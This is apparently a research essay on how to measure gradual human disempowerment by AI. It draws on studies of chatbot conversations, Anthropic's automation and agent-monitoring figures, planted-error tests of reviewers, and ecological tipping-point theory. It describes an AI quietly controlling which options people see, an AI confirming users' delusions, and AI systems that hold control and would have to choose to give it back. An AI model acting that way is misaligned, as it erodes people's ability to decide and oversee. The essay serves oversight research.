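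None of these figures would show agenda control. For example, the committee's seven members might all be human and have to choose between plans A, B and C. Three members prefer A to B and B to C. Two prefer B to C and C to A, and the other two prefer C to A and A to B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. If the committee votes on two of the plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan that enters last always wins. Software that schedules the votes could therefore choose the outcome, even though only humans vote and they always vote for the plan they prefer.

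Leaving an option off the list is simpler and harder to notice. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded. An auditor could look for it by having people list options themselves for a random sample of decisions, without seeing the AI's list. If they often chose something the AI had left out, the AI would be deciding more than it appears from the votes. This would take time, and people who had relied on the AI's lists for years might no longer think of other options.

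Coalition counts also need written rules, and much influence doesn't involve a vote. Boudreaux suggests trends that apply more widely, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. He says he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track the human share of decisive coalitions over time, and policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high. On the committee of seven, reserving four seats for people would prevent an AI majority, but a bloc of three AI members would still need only one human vote to win.

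### What happens in conversations

People might also lose influence over their own beliefs and choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers consider someone disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. They rate the potential for distorted beliefs as severe if, for instance, the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot.

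Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and actions was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people may never notice the distortion or may not come back to report it. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, they estimate that about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

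Claude models also did the rating, after an initial filter that kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is a lenient test, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step of every rating except "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

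The December sample covers one week, so it can't show a trend. To look for one, Sharma and colleagues used conversations on which users had given feedback between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise, particularly after May 2025. The timing matches the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. They mention that users may have come to trust AI more, or that different users may have started giving feedback.

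A change in who gives feedback could easily produce such a rise. In the December sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software. If the rate were 1% for all other conversations, and relationship and lifestyle conversations grew from 10% to 30% of the feedback, the overall rate would rise from 1.7% to 3.1%, even though conversations of each type had not changed.

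Researchers could partly correct for this by calculating the rate for each topic and combining the rates with fixed weights. That would still miss changes within a topic, such as lonelier people starting to ask about relationships. Repeating the random December sample every quarter would be better, as long as the same model rated old and new conversations.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Most people who had clearly adopted a false belief kept believing it and didn't express regret. A company or government that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore see them improve as the problem got worse. Sharma and colleagues also suggest a less worrying reading, that people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't count deference or lost skills in themselves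 as disempowerment, so by their definition someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars hasn't lost influence.

The study's main limitation as evidence on gradual disempowerment is its scale. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything a single conversation can show. Companies and governments could stop needing people even if every user had accurate beliefs and authentic values.

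### How much work AI does

AI use is much easier to measure than the loss of human influence. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society, and some AI companies can measure their own use in detail. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

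Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI collaborates, and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The comparison with February covers only six months.

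*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

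The company reports on itself, using its own models as judges. This could bias the result either way, since an AI company might want to look advanced or cautious. The trend has the same weakness as expert ratings of democracy. If a newer Claude replaces the rating model and gives higher ratings, the share will rise even if the work stays the same. Anthropic could check this by having each new rater score a fixed set of old tasks. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could rate a sample of tasks themselves.

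The jump from under 1% to 26% can also look more sudden than the underlying change, because the figure counts tasks that have crossed the AL4 threshold. Suppose autonomy across tasks follows a bell curve, and the whole curve moves towards that threshold at a constant rate. If 1% of tasks are past the threshold at the start and 26% are past it six months later, about 7% will be past it after three months. The share would rise by 6 points in the first three months and 19 in the next three, even though autonomy rose at the same rate throughout.

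New work also complicates measurement, because AI's share of the work can rise without people giving up any of theirs. In one imaginary company, AI takes over 26 of the 100 tasks that people used to do. In another, people keep doing all 74 of their old tasks, and AI adds 26 that nobody had time for. AI leads 26% of the work in both companies, but only the first has handed over work that people used to lead.

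Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its AI agents, which bear more directly on human influence. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked more than 1 billion of their decisions and blocked about 1 in 47,000 of them. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person.

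Fifty cases a week may be enough if the automated checks work well, and people at the company presumably see much of the agents' work in other ways too. But the blocked actions can't be used to measure the override rate that Boudreaux wants to track, because software does the blocking. The published figures don't show how often a person reviewed an agent's work and rejected it.

### Telling help from displacement

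*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost influence in any important sense, and many would be glad of the help. A reply to the post gives the example of musical instruments, which are technology too and let people compose music they couldn't with their voices alone.

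Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. People who delegate may still have effective decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Data on adoption over time measure none of these. They are still useful because they track the driver, as phosphorus measurements do for a lake. But nobody knows how human influence responds to that driver, or whether it responds the same way in a hospital as in a software company.

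The override rate is a closer measure of influence, but it has a similar ambiguity. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of them, so they override it in 8% of cases. A few years later, they override it in only 1.6%. The system may have improved until it makes mistakes in only 2% of cases, with reviewers still catching 80% of them. Or it may still make mistakes in 10% of cases, with reviewers now catching only 16% of them.

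Planted errors can separate these two explanations. A tester mixes some recommendations that a careful reviewer should reject with the real ones, and counts how many of them the reviewer approves. In the example, careful reviewers would catch 80% of the planted errors and careless ones 16%. The method also solves the reference-point problem on a small scale, because the tester knows the right answer. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, a tester needs roughly 105 planted errors before the fall and 105 after it, which a large organisation could collect in weeks.

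In a reply to the post, another researcher warns that such tests mostly find failures that are expected and easy to define. They may miss cases where a reviewer recognises an error but lets it through because objecting would create legal liability, or where an organisation responds slowly to a problem its reviewers have correctly reported. A tester could catch some of these failures by following each planted error until somebody fixes it, and withdrawing it before it does any harm. The method also works only on tasks where the tester can tell a good answer from a bad one, so it will work least well on the tasks where people depend most on AI.

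The post also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. Loan officers, for example, could forecast an AI system's decisions on new applications. Their score has to be compared with simple guessing. If the system approves 70% of applications, an officer who always answers "approve" will be right 70% of the time, so a score of 75% shows little understanding. Falling scores over several years would suggest that people were losing track of how the system works. But high scores wouldn't show that people control the system, because officers may be able to predict decisions they have no power to change.

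Interviews can reveal what logs don't, such as whether someone got the result they wanted. The post contrasts an artist realising a particular vision with someone prompting an image generator, which is more like choosing from a collection. Both might like the resulting picture, but only an interview would show whether it was the one they had in mind. But people often approve of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, so asking whether AI makes them feel in control may produce misleadingly positive answers. It would be safer to ask about specific events, such as the last time they rejected a recommendation and what happened next.

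An overall index would need to combine several of these measures. An emerging project called the Gradual Disempowerment Index would track how much agency people are losing, according to the published summary of Rob Wiblin's August 2025 interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. As of early October 2026, the project does not appear to have published results, though some may exist that are hard to find.

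An index of human influence would have to weigh gains against losses. If people's influence fell by 10 points in the economy and rose by 6 in politics, an index with equal weights would fall by 2 points. With twice as much weight on politics, it would rise by about two-thirds of a point. No choice of weights is neutral, so publishing the components separately would be more informative than publishing the total.

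### Could any of these series slow down?

Measuring critical slowing down requires a series that returns to a steady level after small shocks, and enough readings to show how quickly it returns. Adoption figures are climbing, so they have no steady level to return to. Seats on a committee change in steps and don't fluctuate around a level. The feedback trend from Sharma and colleagues covers five quarters, which is far too short, although Anthropic could presumably calculate a daily series from its own records.

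Labour's share of GDP has something like a resting level. But a window of 50 quarterly readings covers more than 12 years, and a record twice that long covers 25. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If AI spreads through the economy at even a fraction of that speed, wages and institutions will respond slowly by comparison. Van der Bolt and colleagues found that under these conditions the standard procedure missed most of the tipping points in their models. If human influence is instead lost through steps that can't be reversed, there is no warning signal for the procedure to detect.

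*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of time series. It warns that people might not notice subtle decreases in human control over military AI until they have already given up their authority. But it suggests that, as the concept of gradual disempowerment becomes clearer, methods similar to time-series forecasting or long-term studies might detect these decreases before the worst effects. A clearer definition would tell analysts which series to collect, but slowing down would be a useful signal only if those series had a resting level to return to.

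The best measure is probably the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. They may check less carefully in a busy week and return to normal afterwards. If each lapse lasted longer than the one before, careful checking might be getting harder to sustain. At one reading per working day, collecting 100 readings would take about five months.

Even here, the statistics are difficult. If a lapse takes a month to fade, a 50-day window contains only two or three separate lapses. If reviewers see 20 planted errors a day and catch 80% on average, chance alone gives the daily catch rate a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which would hide much of the autocorrelation. Each new AI model would also change the kinds of error reviewers had to look for. The average catch rate is much easier to measure. A couple of hundred planted errors would reveal a fall from 80% to 60% long before anyone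 could tell whether the lapses were getting longer.

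## Would a warning come while the loss could still be reversed?

If reviewers start to miss more errors, a hospital has to find out, agree on a response and retrain them before the people who could do the training have left. A warning of any slow loss has to meet the same condition. Three periods must fit between the start of the change and the point at which reversal becomes hard:

$$\text{detection delay} + \text{time to decide} + \text{time for the remedy to work} < \text{time until reversal becomes hard}$$

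For the index from the detection-time calculations, which has noise of 2 points and an autocorrelation of 0.5, we assume that a loss of 12 points would be hard to reverse.

| Fall per year | Detection delay | Time until 12 points are lost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 54 years | 120 years | 66 years |
| 0.2 points | 34 years | 60 years | 26 years |
| 0.5 points | 18 years | 24 years | 6 years |
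| 1 point | 12 years | 12 years | almost none |

If a government needs 4 years to choose a remedy and the remedy needs 8 years to stop the fall, the warning has to come at least 12 years before the limit. The two slowest declines leave enough time, even though they take longest to detect. The decline of half a point a year doesn't, because the warning comes only six years before the limit.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that somebody knows where the limit is and that the index falls at a steady rate, whereas an amplifying feedback would make it fall faster.

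### Anglers and fallen trees

In a lake full of large predatory fish, the adults eat most of the smaller fish, so few are left to eat the predators' young. If the adults become scarce, the smaller fish multiply and eat more of the young, which keeps the adults scarce. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) used a model of such a lake to find out how late managers could act and still prevent this shift. It could happen because anglers catch the adults, or because people who build on the shore clear away the fallen trees where the young hide. Managers can cut angling quickly but can restore the shoreline only gradually.

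Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that when angling caused the shift, managers could wait until 10 years into it and still prevent a permanent change by cutting the catch. When shoreline development caused it, they had to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years before the shift began. But large increases in the warning indicators came only once the shift was under way, more than four decades after shoreline restoration needed to start.

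The same alarm could still be useful for angling if managers act very quickly, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) stresses. The researchers who halted an algal bloom after a warning could also act quickly, because they could stop the fertiliser in a day.

The exact numbers of years apply only to one model lake. Another model, of a lake that receives phosphorus, leaves less time even for a quick response. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, found that an indicator had to give at least 20 years' warning to keep the risk of a shift below 5%, even with rapid and intensive management. The warning time needed grew exponentially as intervention took longer.

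Their simulations also show that recovery time depends on the source of the pressure. They raised the phosphorus input to the same level in two ways, through factory discharge and through farm fertiliser, and cut the source to zero after the lake had turned murky. The lake recovered fairly quickly from the factory discharge but took much longer to recover from the fertiliser, because the soil went on releasing phosphorus after farmers had stopped adding it.

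There may also be other drivers that managers can't change quickly. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* concludes that overfishing and climate change together have already pushed Western Baltic cod past a tipping point. Governments can close a fishery within a season but can't cool the sea that quickly. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* (Blöcker, Gutte and colleagues, 2023) notes that tipping dynamics can hinder recovery even where the law requires measures to rebuild the stock.

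### Borrowed time

A warning can still be useful after the driver has passed a slow system's threshold, because people can sometimes bring the driver back across it before the system has fully changed. Hughes and colleagues describe such a system as living on borrowed time.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, worked out how long such a reprieve lasts. For a driver that rises past the threshold and returns along a symmetrical curve, the system avoids tipping if

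$$h < \frac{16\,\tau^2}{t^2}$$

Here $t$ is the time the driver spends beyond the threshold, and $\tau$ is how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance when the driver is at its final level. The size of the overshoot, $h$, is its peak divided by the distance from that final level to the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is at 4°C of global warming and temperatures eventually settle at 1.5°C. An overshoot of 1°C gives an $h$ of 0.4, so the system can spend up to about 6.3 recovery times beyond the threshold and still recover. An overshoot of 2°C reduces that limit to 4.5, so doubling the overshoot shortens the permitted time by only about 30%. If the time were halved, the overshoot could be four times as large.

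Ritchie and colleagues showed this with a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation. A 1°C overshoot that took about 3,500 years to return to 1.5°C shut the circulation down. A 2°C overshoot that took 1,150 years to return weakened it severely, but it recovered.

The rule also makes the results of van der Bolt and colleagues less discouraging, because the sluggish systems in which they found so few warnings have a large $\tau$ and so allow more time after the threshold is crossed. Ritchie and colleagues add that lag-1 autocorrelation can be used to estimate $\tau$, so it could help people judge how long they have even where it gave no warning.

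In this theory, how long a loss can still be reversed depends on how slowly the system responds, how fast people can reverse the driver, and how far back they eventually bring it. Fast systems leave little time. *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements* (Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues, 2026) gives tipping times of about 10 years for warm-water coral reefs and about 10,000 years for the Greenland ice sheet. According to the review, other pressures, such as pollution and overfishing on reefs, can also lower the threshold.

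People can also misuse the idea of borrowed time. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the researcher Steven Lade worries that readers could take the results as permission to wait a century. Peter Cox, a co-author of the 2021 paper, concludes instead that trying to reverse warming is always worthwhile. Both points are reasonable, but estimates of how long warming can safely overshoot a threshold are only as accurate as the models and assumed thresholds behind them, and most of the paper's models have a single variable.

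The reprieve is even less certain when one changing system drives another. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second system can cross its threshold briefly and recover, or tip permanently, depending partly on how strongly the two are linked. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence to spread from the economy to politics in a similar way. If they are right, politicians might have to reverse an economic change to protect their own freedom to act, which would take longer than closing a fishery.

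### The Collingridge dilemma

A technology tends to become hard to change before people learn what to worry about, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

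A loss takes longest to detect at the start, when there are few effects to measure, and longer to reverse as more people use the technology. Waiting for better evidence while use spreads therefore makes the loss slower to reverse, even when nothing visibly gets worse.

*What comes after social tipping?* (Montfort, 2026), an essay on the move away from fossil fuels, describes some of the mechanisms that make a social change stable. People adopt technologies that depend on one another, and infrastructure grows up around them. Montfort wants policymakers to create these lock-ins on purpose so that people don't return to old habits. The same mechanisms would make an unwanted change harder to reverse.

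The dilemma is only a tendency. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, even though they were by then used all over the world. It helped that only a few companies made them and that substitutes were feasible. Collingridge himself recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct later, and keeping them that way, rather than seeking better forecasts.

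### Human influence at two speeds

An annual index of human influence could easily reveal a loss too late to reverse it. If labour's share of US income fell by half a point a year, reliably detecting the decline would take about 17 years. If agreeing on a response took another 3 years and the response took 5 more to work, the share would have fallen by more than 12 points by then.

Data on the use of AI can change much faster. The six-month jump in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads is obvious without a trend test. In this case, the delay comes from working out what the change means and what to do about it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the law didn't enter into force until August 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply later.

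Suppose that people take 3 months to notice a rise in AI use, 18 to establish that it is eroding human skills, 36 to agree on rules and 24 to retrain staff, for a total of 81 months. Better monitoring of AI use that cut the first step to one month would shorten the total by about 2%, while a test of human skills that was already running could save more than a year.

An organisation's dependence on AI combines both kinds of driver from the fishery model. A hospital can switch off software in a day, just as managers can quickly stop angling. But it then needs people who can do the work, and replacing them takes years, as it does to replace fallen trees in shallow water.

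In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human agency could be irreversible. One is that people lose skills, and another is that removing AI from all the decision-making structures that rely on it would be costly and complex. The third applies only in an extreme case, in which AI systems are in control and would have to choose to hand power back.

The stock of skills could also have its own threshold. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community in which good decisions need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People maintain the shared knowledge by learning, and AI advice gives them less reason to learn. According to the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and there is a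 critical level of general knowledge at which the community can tip. The working paper is theoretical, so it shows how such a threshold could arise but not where it would be.

### Switching the AI off

A more direct test of whether people could take a task back is to withdraw the AI system for a while and measure how well they do without it and how quickly they improve.

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps in the bowel. Afterwards, the centres did some examinations with AI and some without, depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that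 can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors were experienced, so a fall of that size within three months would be worrying if AI caused it. But the study was observational and didn't compare these centres with any that never adopted AI. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or seen different patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

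The fall is harder to interpret because doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Their skills may have declined, with AI making up only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate both with and without AI. The 3-point difference is also small enough to be due to chance.

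The study also doesn't show how fast doctors recover, because they kept using AI on other days. A proper withdrawal test would switch AI off at randomly chosen centres for several months and keep it on at others. It would need about 1,100 examinations before and 1,100 after to detect a fall from 28% to 22% with 90% reliability. At roughly 100 examinations a week, chance alone would give the weekly rate a standard deviation of about 4 points, so four centres couldn't track the recovery from week to week.

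The test resembles a method from ecology. Dakos and colleagues say the most direct way to detect critical slowing down is to measure how quickly a system recovers from a disturbance, but that this requires a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of when the system is back at equilibrium. Withdrawing software on a known date meets the first requirement. The second depends on whether anyone measured performance before the AI was introduced, as the Polish centres did.

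An ecologist disturbs a lake slightly to learn how stable its present state is, but withdrawing AI tests whether the earlier state can still be reached. That is more like cutting the phosphorus at Lake Veluwe to see whether the plants come back. Slow recovery is bad news in either case. After a withdrawal, it also shows how long the remedy takes, which is useful to know even if the theory of tipping points doesn't apply.

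Repeating the test every year would show whether that time was growing. The average could still hide a problem, because people who trained before AI keep skills that their successors never learned. Suppose that older reviewers catch 80% of planted errors without AI and newer ones catch 50%. If 3% of the staff are replaced each year, the average falls by only 0.9 points a year. Testing each group on about 50 planted errors and comparing the results would reveal the gap immediately.

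Withdrawal can also do harm, since a missed adenoma may become a cancer. Hospitals could avoid some of this harm by testing doctors on recorded examinations, although people who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual.

Moon and Boudreaux propose more broadly that organisations should benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making, which they say means keeping the expertise, institutional knowledge and arrangements for deliberation that people would need to reverse course. A withdrawal test could measure the expertise, but it wouldn't show whether a company could afford to use it. A bank might manage well without AI for a month and still be unable to give it up while its competitors keep theirs, so even if every bank passed the test, that wouldn't prove that banking as a whole could go back.

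### Thresholds agreed in advance

The time to decide is the easiest part of the condition to shorten, because people can decide how to respond before the warning comes. Biggs and colleagues recommend defining critical levels of an indicator at which managers should act, instead of looking for changes in the indicator. For instance, a hospital could agree in advance to have its staff work without AI one day a week if they catch too few planted errors.

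Any trigger level can be criticized as arbitrary, but the timing condition helps a little because it lets the hospital work backwards from the point where the loss becomes irreversible. Suppose the hospital believes that it couldn't retrain its staff if they caught fewer than 50% of errors without AI, that the rate could fall by 3 points a year, and that retraining takes 4 years. It then has to act before the rate falls below 62%. With 200 planted errors, the measured rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a trigger near 70% leaves a reasonable margin. This calculation makes the assumptions explicit, but the 50% is still a guess. Nobody has a comparable figure for human influence over a whole society.

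People may also game the measure. A hospital that wants to avoid the trigger could put its best reviewers on duty on test days or train staff to recognise planted errors. Unannounced tests by outsiders would make this harder. Changing the errors regularly would also help, although the tester would have to keep them equally difficult to spot.

False alarms are a more serious problem. With the trigger at 70%, a hospital whose true rate is steady at 80% would almost never set it off by chance, but one steady at 72% would do so in about one test in four. Contamin and Ellison treat it as a fault if an indicator warns so early that intervening is too costly or unnecessary. If only 30% of alarms are right, acting on all of them is worthwhile only when the harm prevented exceeds about three times the cost of acting. It therefore makes sense to use cheap measures, such as a larger test, at the first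 trigger and keep expensive ones for a second.

The hardest problem is keeping the commitment once it requires a large sacrifice. Anthropic had promised to pause developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its safety policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

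A respectable argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may only let less careful ones get ahead. But Anthropic could have considered that argument when it made the promise, and the argument will apply to almost any threshold that a company sets for itself in a competitive market. It also matches the prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that competition penalises whoever holds back. A threshold is more likely to survive if it binds all the competitors and if someone who doesn't compete with them decides when they have crossed it. Agreeing on such a rule also takes time, so people would have to start before any indicator had reached the level that triggers it.
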